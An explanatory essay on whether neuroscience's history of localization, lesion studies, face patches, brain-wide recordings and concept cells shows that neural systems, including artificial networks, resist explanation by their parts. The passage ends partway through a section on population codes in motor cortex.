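# Does neuroscience show that complex neural systems resist being explained by their parts?

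## What does it mean to explain a neural system by its parts?

For about two hundred years, neuroscientists have tried to understand nervous systems by dividing them into parts and finding out what each part does. This approach has had many successes, but it has always had critics. Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* describes critics who claim that brain regions do not specialise in particular mental operations, and that any science that assumes they do is misguided. Some people now cite the record of neuroscience as evidence that nobody will explain artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, by their parts either. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a part and what counts as an explanation.

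### Brains and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. Most neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that travel down the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends at a synapse, the junction with another neuron. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron, changing its voltage. Depending on the synapse, the signal makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. A circuit is a group of neurons that connect through synapses and produce some effect together. It may contain a few dozen neurons or many millions.

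An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that borrows a few of these ideas. Each of its units takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as turning negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2, so under that rule the activation is 0. Programmers choose the layout of the units, but an automatic training procedure sets the weights, and a large network can have billions of them. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that training gives a network's components specialised roles that its programmers do not usually anticipate. They therefore propose that researchers investigate a complex network the way biologists investigate an organism.

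### Mechanisms and the search for them

Biologists usually explain something by describing a mechanism. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this definition among the most commonly cited. In the synapse, the entities include the neurotransmitter and the receptor, and the activities include diffusing and binding. The organisation matters just as much, because the two cells have to lie close together and the steps have to happen in order. Machamer and colleagues sketch a mechanism as A→B→C and emphasise the arrows, which represent activities. If nobody can say what activity leads from A to B, the explanation has a gap, however much anyone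 knows about A and B.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, worry that describing a mechanism as having a start and a finish encourages people to think of processes that run in a straight line, when a biological mechanism responds continuously to the larger mechanism around it. Their own definition drops that wording and keeps the parts, the operations and the organisation. Their example is the heart, which pumps blood because its chambers contract, its valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and these operations are timed to work together. They add that people do the explaining, using a model of the mechanism such as a diagram or a simulation, so a mechanism can exist and work without anyone having an explanation of it.

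Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word has the same meaning in mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to explain a trained network by its internal parts and their interactions.

Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering complexity*, describe two strategies that scientists use together to find mechanisms. Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, or its behaviour into operations, so that a researcher can study each one largely on its own. Localization means assigning an operation to a particular physical part. In its crudest form, which they call direct localization, a researcher assigns a whole ability to a single part. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, explains that even a correct result of this kind is disappointing because it identifies what produces the ability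 but not how, so the original problem recurs within that part.

The more serious version, complex localization, splits the ability into smaller operations and looks for a part to match each one. Those parts may be scattered across the brain, serve several abilities and work in parallel. Complex localization is therefore consistent with evidence that reading, for example, involves many brain regions and that each of them also does other things. Ylikoski says that when a match fails, the researcher learns that the ability was split in the wrong way or not far enough.

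If every failure is a reason to split the system again, it is hard to see what could count against the strategy. Ylikoski accepts that repeated failure should eventually make researchers doubt that the system divides at all, though he does not say how many failures that would take. He thinks cognitive neuroscience is too young to have reached that point.

A steam engine shows how an investigator can divide a system into the wrong parts. To hold the engine at a steady speed, a programmer might write one step that measures the speed, one that compares it with the target and one that calculates a correction. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, contrasts this kind of program with James Watt's governor, which uses a spindle and two hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage begins to close the steam valve. Each part of the governor has a task, but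 these tasks don't match the steps in the program. An investigator who looked for the part that calculates the correction would not find it, and might wrongly conclude that the governor has no working parts.

The vision scientist David Marr argued that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The top level covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition fits the rules people expect a bill to follow, such as that the order of the goods should not change the total. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and which steps it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device, with its wheels or transistors. The three levels constrain one another only loosely. A child with a pencil can follow the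 same steps as the register, and no one could learn what a bill is from a complete inventory of the wheels.

### When a system divides well

Whether decomposition works depends on the system. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic account of when it does. A system is nearly decomposable when the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. Over short periods, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, each depends on the others only in aggregate, so a summary of the others is enough to account for their effect on it.

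Simon illustrates this with heat in a building where thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions separate the cubicles within each room. The smallest version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room with a coupling of 1. It also passes between A1 and B1, and between A2 and B2, with a coupling of 0.01. The temperature of A1 then changes at the rate

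(A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1)

and the other three cubicles follow equations of the same form. The difference between A1 and A2 shrinks at a rate of about 2, because each cubicle moves towards the other at a rate of 1. The difference between the two rooms' average temperatures shrinks at a rate of 0.02, by the same reasoning. (A rate of 2 means that after time t a fraction e^(−2t) of the difference remains.)

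If A1 and A2 start at 30 and 20 degrees, and B1 and B2 at 10 and 0, the ten-degree gap inside each room falls to about 0.2 degrees after 2 units of time. The room averages barely move, from 25 and 5 to 24.6 and 5.4. A researcher who didn't know about room B would predict that room A settles at 25 degrees, and would be wrong by only 0.4 degrees at that point. At 100 units, the rooms differ by about 2.7 degrees. To predict that difference, the researcher needs the two starting averages but not the temperatures of individual cubicles.

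If every coupling is 1, this separation disappears. The difference between the rooms now shrinks at a rate of 2, as fast as the differences within each room. After 2 units of time, room A is at about 15.2 degrees, and the prediction of the researcher who ignored room B is off by almost 10 degrees. The equations also no longer give any reason to pair A1 with A2 rather than with B1.

The behaviour of this second system still divides into separate pieces, but each piece is a pattern spread over all four cubicles. For example, the quantity A1 + A2 − B1 − B2 decays at a rate of 2 whatever else the temperatures are doing, and two similar combinations behave just as independently. This is possible because the equations are linear, meaning that the effects add up. Neurons and most artificial networks do not obey equations that simple. Even so, the example shows that a system whose physical components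 are not separable can still be divided in another way.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems, though a tiny share of all imaginable systems, are common in nature, and he used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus's watch falls to pieces whenever the phone interrupts him, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, draw the lesson that evolved systems are likely to have nearly decomposable architectures. That is a reason to expect separable parts in a brain, but the argument is about what evolution tends to produce, and Simon warned against taking the 4,000 figure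 seriously for biology.

He also recognised that his evidence might be skewed, because complex systems that do not divide into parts might largely escape people's observation and understanding. The world would then look more decomposable than it is. He left this question open. He also noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. A neuron may therefore share a subsystem with one at the opposite end of the brain but not with its neighbour.

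### Several meanings of "modular"

People often put the question as whether the brain is modular, and the word causes a good deal of trouble. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, blames terminological disputes, vagueness about the central features of a module, and a lack of agreement about how to show that one exists. At least five meanings are in circulation:

- An anatomical area, which has a location and a boundary in the tissue.
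- A cluster in a wiring graph, meaning a group of neurons or regions with more connections among themselves than chance would give.
- A functionally specialised part, which does an identifiable job.
- A faculty in the sense of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose modules are "encapsulated": they cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. A person who has measured two lines and knows that they are equal may still see one of them as longer.
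- A part that someone can change or remove without changing how the other parts work.

A system can be modular in one of these senses but not in another, as the macaque visual system shows. Bechtel cites a map by the neuroscientists Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen with 32 visual regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. Regions this interconnected are hardly encapsulated, yet recordings suggest that they do different work, with some handling colour and others shape or movement. Bechtel calls this weak modularity, which is all that a mechanistic explanation needs.

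Separate clusters of wiring also need not do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that structural separation in small artificial networks guaranteed specialisation only when the separation was extreme. Specialisation can still arise in a divided network. In an older experiment that Bechtel describes, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto gave a system three separate networks and a fourth that selected which of them would respond. During training, one network came to handle where a letter was and another came to handle which letter it was, although nobody had assigned those tasks. So a wiring cluster is a reasonable place to look for a specialised part, but finding the cluster does not show that the part is there.

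### Three claims about parts

People who say a neural system resists explanation by its parts may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

They may mean that the system has no separable parts, because its interactions are so strong and widespread that no division yields pieces a researcher could study even roughly alone. This is hard to prove, because the failure of one division leaves the others untested. *Emergence in the brain, Part II*, for example, raises the possibility that some brain regions have no well-defined function, and that two or more regions carry out a basic function only together. If so, the group of regions might still be a good part even though a single region is not. *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013) goes further and argues that neuroscience already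 contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. But Burnston, in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, objects to inferring that mechanistic explanation fails from complexity alone, or from a part behaving differently in different contexts.

They may instead mean that parts exist but current methods miss them. The investigator of Watt's governor was in this position, and researchers who study artificial networks one unit at a time may be too. Williams and colleagues note that individual units and weights often fail to match any meaningful function, which has led researchers to look for parts that spread across many units. They also doubt that a network has one true set of parts, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. That seems right, but accepting more ways of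 dividing a network makes it harder to show that it has no parts.

Or they may grant that researchers can find the parts but deny that finding them is enough to explain the system. Researchers still have to work out how the parts interact and show how they produce the behaviour, a step that Kästner and Crook call recomposition. Accurate prediction does not replace this step. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a falling barometer lets people predict a storm but plays no part in causing it. Similarly, a model could forecast every spike in a circuit without explaining why the spikes occur.

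The three claims call for different remedies. Better instruments and analysis would help if researchers have missed some parts, but not if the parts do not exist. If researchers already know the parts, they probably need a theory. But a single result can fit all three claims. Suppose a researcher silences the neurons of a circuit one at a time and the animal's behaviour never changes. The circuit may have no separable parts, or its parts may be groups of neurons that the researcher never silenced together. Each neuron may also have a definite job, with a second neuron making up for its loss. In that case, the researcher could know every job and still have to work out how the jobs combine.

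## Are mental functions located in particular regions of the brain?

The first proposed parts of the brain were regions large enough to see with the naked eye. Most of the argument since has been about the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Some researchers have held that each area of cortex has its own function, and others that the cortex works as a whole, with any area able to take over the work of another.

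### Skulls, pigeons and two patients

Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a German physician, claimed that the mind consists of 27 faculties, such as wit, religious feeling and a gift for music, and that each has its own organ in the brain. *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology* traces the idea to his schooldays, when he noticed that classmates with a good memory for words often had bulging eyes. He came to believe that the organs press on the skull and that an examiner can therefore judge a person's faculties by feeling for bumps.

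Experiments soon contradicted Gall's claim that the sexual drive is located in the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain. Eling and Finger (2019) explain in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* that he relied mainly on differences between male and female skulls. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens instead made lesions, mostly in birds, destroying tissue to see what would fail. He concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement. Gall replied that such operations were too imprecise to support conclusions, but Flourens's answer has lasted.

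Flourens had therefore localized a function himself, yet he denied that different parts of the cerebral hemispheres had different functions. When he sliced the hemispheres away little by little, perception, judgement and will seemed to weaken together. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* quotes his conclusion that "Unity is the great reigning principle". But his experiments were poorly suited to detecting separate functions, because birds lack the layered, folded cortex of a human or a monkey, and it is hard to tell by watching a pigeon whether it has lost its judgement or its will.

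Paul Broca, a surgeon in Paris, made progress in 1861 by studying a much narrower ability, the articulation of words. Some patients had lost it even though they understood what people said to them, could move their tongue and lips freely and could often write. Broca reasoned that if damage anywhere in the cortex could cause this loss, the ability had no particular location, and other abilities of the same kind probably had none either. If the damage always lay in one convolution, or fold, of the cortex, then at least one ability was localized.

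Broca's patient Leborgne, who for 21 years had said little except "tan", died in April 1861. The damage to his brain was worst towards the back of the third fold of the left frontal lobe. In November Broca presented the case of Lelong, an 84-year-old who had lost his speech after a stroke. Hektoen International (2021) quotes Broca's report that the second lesion occupied "exactly the same seat as with the first".

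Broca had evidence from only two patients, and he never cut open Leborgne's brain. According to *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009), later imaging of both brains has partly vindicated him. The scans, which Nina Dronkers and colleagues published in 2007, also showed that the damage extended far below the surface. Neurologists have since found that damage limited to the area now named after Broca usually causes speech problems that fade. He was right that a lesion can take away speech and leave understanding largely intact, but less accurate about which tissue was responsible.

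Support for localization grew over the next twenty years. At a medical congress in London in 1881, Friedrich Goltz presented a dog that could still move around after losing much of its cortex, and David Ferrier presented a monkey paralysed on one side by a small lesion. Most people thought Ferrier had won the debate.

### Lashley's rats

The American psychologist Karl Lashley reopened the question in the 1920s with measurements, which his predecessors had lacked. He trained rats to run through a maze to food, removed part of their cortex, and counted the errors they made when he tested them again. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* (Gruevska, 2022) describes one such experiment, in which 19 rats lost between 14% and 50% of their cortex. Other rats had the operation before they learned a maze.

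Rats that had lost more cortex tended to make more errors while learning a maze, and the location of the damage seemed to make little difference. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley report that the correlation between lesion size and errors (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was 0.86 for a maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 for one with three and 0.30 for one with a single blind alley.

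Lashley concluded that the loss depends on how much tissue is missing (mass action) and that any intact part of an area can apparently carry out functions that another part has lost (equipotentiality). He had also tried cutting the connections between areas. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he reports that the most capable rat he ever studied had cuts running the whole length of each hemisphere. He argued that memory "is not a function of individual cells" and belongs to the whole mass of tissue.

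Lashley and Wiley then repeated the work with 127 lesioned rats and 60 normal ones. All but a few of them learned the same maze with eight blind alleys, and the errors followed a curve:

E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698 × L)

Here E is the number of errors and L is the percentage of cortex missing. On this curve, errors double with roughly every ten percentage points of cortex lost. A rat missing 20% would make about 155 errors and one missing 30% would make about 310, whereas the normal rats averaged 33. Lashley and Wiley attached no importance to the exact formula, but they found no threshold below which damage was harmless.

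The evidence on location was weaker. Lashley and Wiley admitted that the groups in the 1929 study had overlapped, which would have made the areas look more alike than they were. This time they selected rats whose damage lay mostly in one area and covered about 16% of the cortex. Rats with damage to the motor area made an average of 154 errors, compared with 173 for the touch area, 157 for vision and only 92 for hearing. Each group had 11 to 14 rats, and Lashley and Wiley called their data "inconclusive" on whether the areas were exactly equivalent.

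A brain with specialised regions could produce Lashley's results. Suppose a rat uses four abilities to learn a maze, and each depends on a different quarter of the cortex. Removing any one quarter will do about the same harm, and removing two will do more. If the rat can partly make up for a missing ability with the others, each further removal will do more harm than the last, because fewer abilities remain to compensate. The experimenter will see mass action and equipotentiality even though each ability depends on a particular region.

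The psychologist Walter Hunter made an objection of this kind in 1930, pointing to the many senses a rat can use in a maze. Lashley replied that taking away a rat's sight or another sense did much less harm than destroying the matching area of cortex. The visual area must therefore do more for maze learning than pass on what the eyes see. But this doesn't show that it does the same work as the motor area. It may do a second specialised job, such as helping the rat keep track of where it is.

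Later experiments found that location does matter. Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, trained 22 rats on Lashley's own eight-alley maze, maze III, and then made small lesions in three places. Rats with damage to part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, or to the middle of the frontal cortex made significantly more errors after surgery. Rats with damage at the front tip did as well as rats given a sham operation. The parietal lesions destroyed only 5% to 10% of the cortex, and the harmless lesions at the front tip were of similar size. None of the nine rats with the smallest lesions in Lashley's study had lost that much parietal cortex or had any damage in the middle frontal area.

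The numbers also make the surgery look more precise than it was. Gruevska reports that the Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated the experiments in 1931 and found that all the rats he operated on had lost fine control of their movements. He warned that the hot instrument used for such lesions could kill cells well beyond the visible wound.

Lashley had looked mainly in the cortex. In 1984, David McCormick and Richard Thompson reported that a small lesion in a rabbit's cerebellum abolishes a learned eyeblink, which the rabbit makes when it hears a tone that has repeatedly been paired with a puff of air. The rabbit can still blink at the puff itself, so at least one memory depends on a very small piece of tissue.

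### Faces and language

The best modern evidence for specialised regions comes from studies of how the brain responds to faces. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun showed 15 people pictures of faces and common objects in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks oxygen in the blood as an indirect sign of neural activity. In 12 of them, one patch on the underside of the brain responded more to the faces than to the objects. The researchers named this patch the fusiform face area.

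A scanner averages over many thousands of neurons, so the patch might still have contained a mixture of cells with only a slight preference for faces. Researchers could look more closely in macaque monkeys, which have several similar face patches in each hemisphere, by recording from individual cells. Doris Tsao and colleagues reported in 2006 that 97% of the visually responsive neurons in one of these patches responded selectively to faces.

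Activity in a region does not by itself show that an animal relies on it, but stimulating the region gives better evidence. Arash Afraz and colleagues (2006) trained monkeys to judge whether a noisy picture showed a face. A weak current at a face-selective site made the monkeys more likely to answer "face". Sebastian Moeller and colleagues (2017) had monkeys judge whether two pictures in a row were the same. Stimulating a face patch strongly distorted how the monkeys saw faces. It did not affect how they saw many other objects, but it did alter how they saw some, including round ones such as apples. Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2012) stimulated the fusiform face area of a patient awaiting epilepsy surgery, who reported that the doctor's face had turned into someone else's.

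Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that results like these show that a region is involved in seeing faces but not what it computes. Le Chang and Doris Tsao took up that second question in 2017. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance once shape was set aside, such as skin tone. They then recorded 205 neurons in the face patches of two monkeys. The firing rate of a typical neuron was close to a weighted sum:

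r = c + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₀f₅₀

The f values describe the face, and c and the weights w are fixed for that neuron. Each neuron therefore measures how far a face lies along one direction in a 50-dimensional space. 205 such measurements are enough to solve for the 50 unknown numbers, and Chang and Tsao used them to reconstruct faces that looked very much like the ones the monkeys had seen. The formula also predicts that even two faces that look quite different should produce the same response in a neuron if their weighted sums are equal. Chang and Tsao tested this and found it largely true. The formula explains much more than where face recognition happens, although it doesn't explain how earlier stages turn an image into those 50 numbers.

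Language provides similar evidence on a larger scale. In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev described the language network as a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. These areas respond when people read, listen or speak, and they respond similarly to different languages. They respond little or not at all to arithmetic, music or demanding memory tasks. Some people with severe damage to the network have lost nearly all their language but can still do sums and work out what other people are thinking.

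The exact position of these areas varies from person to person, so Fedorenko's group finds them separately in each participant, typically by comparing the response to sentences with the response to lists of made-up words. This method has shown that Broca's area contains tissue that responds selectively to language right next to tissue that responds to difficult tasks of almost any kind. If researchers instead line up many brains and average them, the two blur together and the area appears unspecialized.

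Fedorenko and her colleagues have found that all the main areas of the language network respond to both grammar and the meanings of words. So language can be located in a particular network, but they have not found separate areas within it for grammar and word meaning.

### Overlapping patterns and shared regions

James Haxby and colleagues gave the best-known reply to the idea of a face area in 2001. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. They recorded the whole pattern of strong and weak responses across the underside of the temporal lobe, rather than looking for the spot that responded most to each category. They then split each person's data in half and checked whether the pattern for shoes, for example, in one half was more like the pattern for shoes in the other half than the pattern for another category. Patterns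 for the same category were more alike in 96% of comparisons.

Haxby and colleagues then left out the tissue that responded most to a category and repeated the analysis on the rest. The method still worked nearly as well. Tissue that responded more strongly to other things also contained information about faces, so looking only at the strongest responses had missed much of the information in the cortex. They concluded that representations of faces and objects are widely distributed and overlap.

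In 2010 Michael Anderson argued that evolution and learning put existing brain circuits to new uses, so that a new ability is mostly a new combination of old regions. He called this theory neural reuse. His evidence came from more than a thousand imaging experiments, in which a typical region of cortex was active in tasks from many domains, such as language, memory, attention and movement control. If he is right, a region may still do one basic operation, but a name such as "language area" describes one of the region's uses rather than that operation.

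Some of this overlap probably comes from averaging across people, as the example of Broca's area shows. Averaging can't explain all of it, because some tissue responds to many kinds of difficult task even within one person's brain. Reuse is also compatible with complex localization, which assigns parts to the smaller operations within an ability, because several abilities may use the same operation. The theory mainly challenges matching one whole ability to one region, as Gall tried to do.

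### Recording from the whole mouse brain

Most of these studies looked at regions that the researchers already suspected were involved. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups in Europe and the United States, tried to avoid this by recording almost everywhere in the mouse brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The probes covered 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 units. Many of these units mix signals from several neurons, but 75,708 were clearly separate neurons.

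In each trial a striped patch appeared at one side of a screen, and the mouse had to move it to the middle by turning a small wheel with its front paws. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a short delay. The patch varied from clear to invisible. For stretches of 20 to 100 trials it appeared on one side 80% of the time, so the mouse could also use recent trials to guide its choice. The mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials.

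Meshulam and colleagues found signals of some of these variables almost everywhere. They could tell from activity in nearly every region they analysed whether the mouse had just received a reward, and they could read the speed of the wheel from 163 of 201 regions. Signals of the mouse's choice were also widespread. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, about 4% of neurons fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn it, and some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain and hindbrain, well below the cortex.

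Signals about the patch's position were more confined. Only about 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right in the first tenth of a second, once the analysis accounted for the mouse's choice and expectations. The signal appeared after roughly 34 milliseconds in the visual part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and after 42 milliseconds in the primary visual cortex. It reached several regions of the midbrain and hindbrain at around 100 to 120 milliseconds. However, one of the more sensitive analyses found traces of the patch's position in 104 regions.

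Meshulam and colleagues say that their results rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems produces a given behaviour, but that the data can't show whether the different systems make different contributions. The reward signal illustrates the difficulty. A mouse licks when it gets water, and much of the activity after a reward rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the licking. The apparent brain-wide signal about success may therefore mostly reflect tongue movements. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, read the details of licking movements from activity in more than 20 regions.

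### Decodable, used and computed

Decoding a variable means predicting it from neural activity, usually with a statistical model trained on part of the data. Successful decoding shows that the activity carries information about the variable, but not that the rest of the brain uses that information or that the recorded region produced it.

In the mouse task, a decoder can appear to find visual information in a region that has none. Suppose a region's activity reflects the mouse's upcoming choice but not what is on the screen. Because the mouse is right 81% of the time, a decoder that detects the choice and predicts that the patch was on the matching side will also be right about 81% of the time. Meshulam and colleagues warn about this problem, and they added an analysis that compares only trials in which one variable differs and the others are the same. Fewer regions passed that test.

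Even when a brain region carries real information, that information may be only a copy from another region. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends copies to other regions, which can use them to tell the animal's own movements from changes in the outside world. A decoder could read the movement from every region that receives a copy, including regions that don't help produce the movement.

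Everything that a person can see in a face has to pass through the retina, so a powerful enough decoder could identify the face from the retina alone, even though the retina does not recognise faces. A region computes the identity of a face if it turns signals from which identity is hard to read into signals from which it is easy to read, and other regions then depend on the result. So it can be true both that information about faces can be decoded from many regions and that the face patches compute the identity of faces. Haxby's results support the first claim. The stimulation experiments and Chang and Tsao's simple code are evidence for the second, though they don't show that the face patches compute identity alone.

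Researchers can narrow the gap by checking which signals predict behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues in which researchers could decode an object's category from signals across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. The more direct test is to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes. Meshulam and colleagues note that scientists have sometimes silenced regions with clear decision signals and seen little effect.

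### Which functions localize well

Lashley and Wiley listed 22 correlations between lesion size and performance, and most were either above 0.50 or close to zero. The correlation was high for maze learning. It was near zero for pattern vision, the ability to tell shapes apart, which depended on whether a critical area Lashley had identified in the visual cortex survived, rather than on the total amount of damage. The same laboratory, using the same kind of animal and surgery, therefore found that pattern vision depended on a particular area while maze learning seemed to depend on the whole cortex.

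The functions that localize well tend to be narrow, such as the early stages of sight, hearing and touch, the control of particular muscles, the recognition of faces and some simple learned reflexes. Language is broader, but it localizes well to a network of areas. Learning a maze, making a decision and reasoning do not localize to a single region, and neither do memory and intelligence as general abilities. These are names for things that an animal or a person does, and each probably draws on many operations. Broca complained in 1861 that the greatest obstacle to localization was uncertainty about how to divide the mind into functions, and that uncertainty is still a large part of the problem.

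Recordings of choice signals in the mouse brain fit two possibilities: many regions may do different jobs, or many regions may share one job. It is therefore too early to conclude that every broad ability will eventually divide into narrow ones with neat locations. The evidence does count against the idea that the cortex is uniform. According to the summary in *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), even Lashley ended his 1950 paper by saying that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, which is a much weaker claim than equipotentiality across the whole cortex.

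Lashley's other complaint has held up better. In 1930 he accepted that destroying specific areas produces specific symptoms, but he said this had not shown how the areas work or influence one another. Researchers have begun to explain this for faces. They still cannot explain how the language network turns a string of words into a thought, although they can locate the network in almost anyone within a few minutes of scanning.

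## Does a single neuron have a job of its own?

A region of cortex contains millions of neurons, so a researcher can know what the region does without knowing what each cell contributes. Some neuroscientists think a single neuron often has an identifiable job, such as signalling that a vertical edge or a particular person is in view. Others think neurons carry useful information mainly in groups, and that one cell's activity means little by itself.

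### The neuron doctrine

The case for single neurons having jobs of their own began with studies of vision. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that the cells carrying signals out of a frog's retina come in five classes, each of which responds to its own pattern of light and movement. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), the British vision researcher Horace Barlow recalls that neither he nor Keffer Hartline believed much of this at first, although both had recorded from the same kind of cell.

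David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found something similar in the visual cortex of cats. By 1962 they had described 303 cells, most of which responded to a line or edge at a particular angle. A cell that fired rapidly to a vertical bar would stop firing as the bar tilted. They also proposed how a cell could do this job. Cells in the thalamus respond to small round spots of light. If a cortical cell receives signals from several of these cells whose spots lie in a row, a bar along the row will excite them all at once, while a bar across it will excite only one or two.

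In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow turned such findings into a general doctrine of five "dogmas". The first is that scientists should explain the nervous system at the level of cells, rather than at a larger or smaller scale. The second is that the senses represent the world as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that development and experience match each neuron to a pattern that recurs in the animal's surroundings. The fourth, and boldest, is that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The fifth is that faster firing in such a neuron corresponds to greater certainty that its pattern is present.

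Barlow did not claim that the brain uses only one neuron to represent each object. That more extreme idea was already nicknamed the "grandmother cell", after Lettvin's joke about a cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

### Concept cells

The best evidence for Barlow's fourth dogma comes from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in a patient's brain to find where the seizures start, and researchers use the same electrodes to record from individual neurons in the medial temporal lobe (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*). This region, on the inner side of the brain near the ears, includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

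In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from eight such patients, who saw about 94 pictures in an average session. The electrodes picked up 993 units, 343 of them clearly single neurons. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes the most famous of them, which responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. Another neuron responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name and to his name spoken by a computer voice. Quian Quiroga later named these neurons concept cells.

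Such cells are rarer than the famous examples suggest. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep reflects contents, not sequence of events* (2026) reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of them also responded to the written name of what the picture showed.

Many of the cells are also less selective than they first appear. The Aniston neuron did not fire when she stood next to Brad Pitt, but *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it did fire to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *A theory of the brain* mentions one neuron that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that responded to a spider and a snake but not to other animals. These pairs suggest that a concept cell may respond to a small group of related things.

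### How many neurons respond to one concept?

A calculation rules out one neuron per concept. The two medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons. Suppose researchers record 100 of them and show 100 pictures. If only one neuron responded to each picture, the chance of recording the right neuron for a given picture would be one in ten million, and the chance of finding a match for any of the 100 pictures would be about one in 100,000. Researchers regularly find such matches, so each concept must activate a great many neurons.

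In 2006 Stephen Waydo and colleagues used a more careful version of this argument to estimate that a typical picture activates about half a percent of the neurons in the area, or roughly five million. This implies that each neuron responds to about half a percent of the things a person can recognise, which is roughly 50 to 150 things if an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000.

A neuron that responds to 50 concepts is likely to look as if it responds to only one when it is tested with a small sample of pictures. Suppose the 50 are out of 10,000 possible concepts, and a researcher shows 100 pictures at random. The neuron has about a 61% chance of responding to none of them, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and a 9% chance of responding to two or more. So of the neurons that respond at all, roughly three quarters will respond to only one picture.

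The estimate of half a percent is probably too high. Researchers tend to choose pictures of people and places that the patient knows well, which are more likely to produce a response. Electrodes also tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. However, a neuron that does not respond to any of the 100 pictures may still be a concept cell for something the researchers did not show. The results fit Barlow's prediction that only a small fraction of neurons would be active at once, but they do not show that any neuron is devoted to one person.

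### Codes spread across a population

Hu and colleagues date the shift from single cells to populations partly to a 1986 study of movement by Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues. When a monkey reaches for something, neurons in its motor cortex change their firing, but each one responds to a wide range of directions. Its firing rate is roughly

r = b + k × cos(θ − p)

where θ is the direction of the movement, p is the direction for which the cell fires most, b is its average rate and k is the size of the change.

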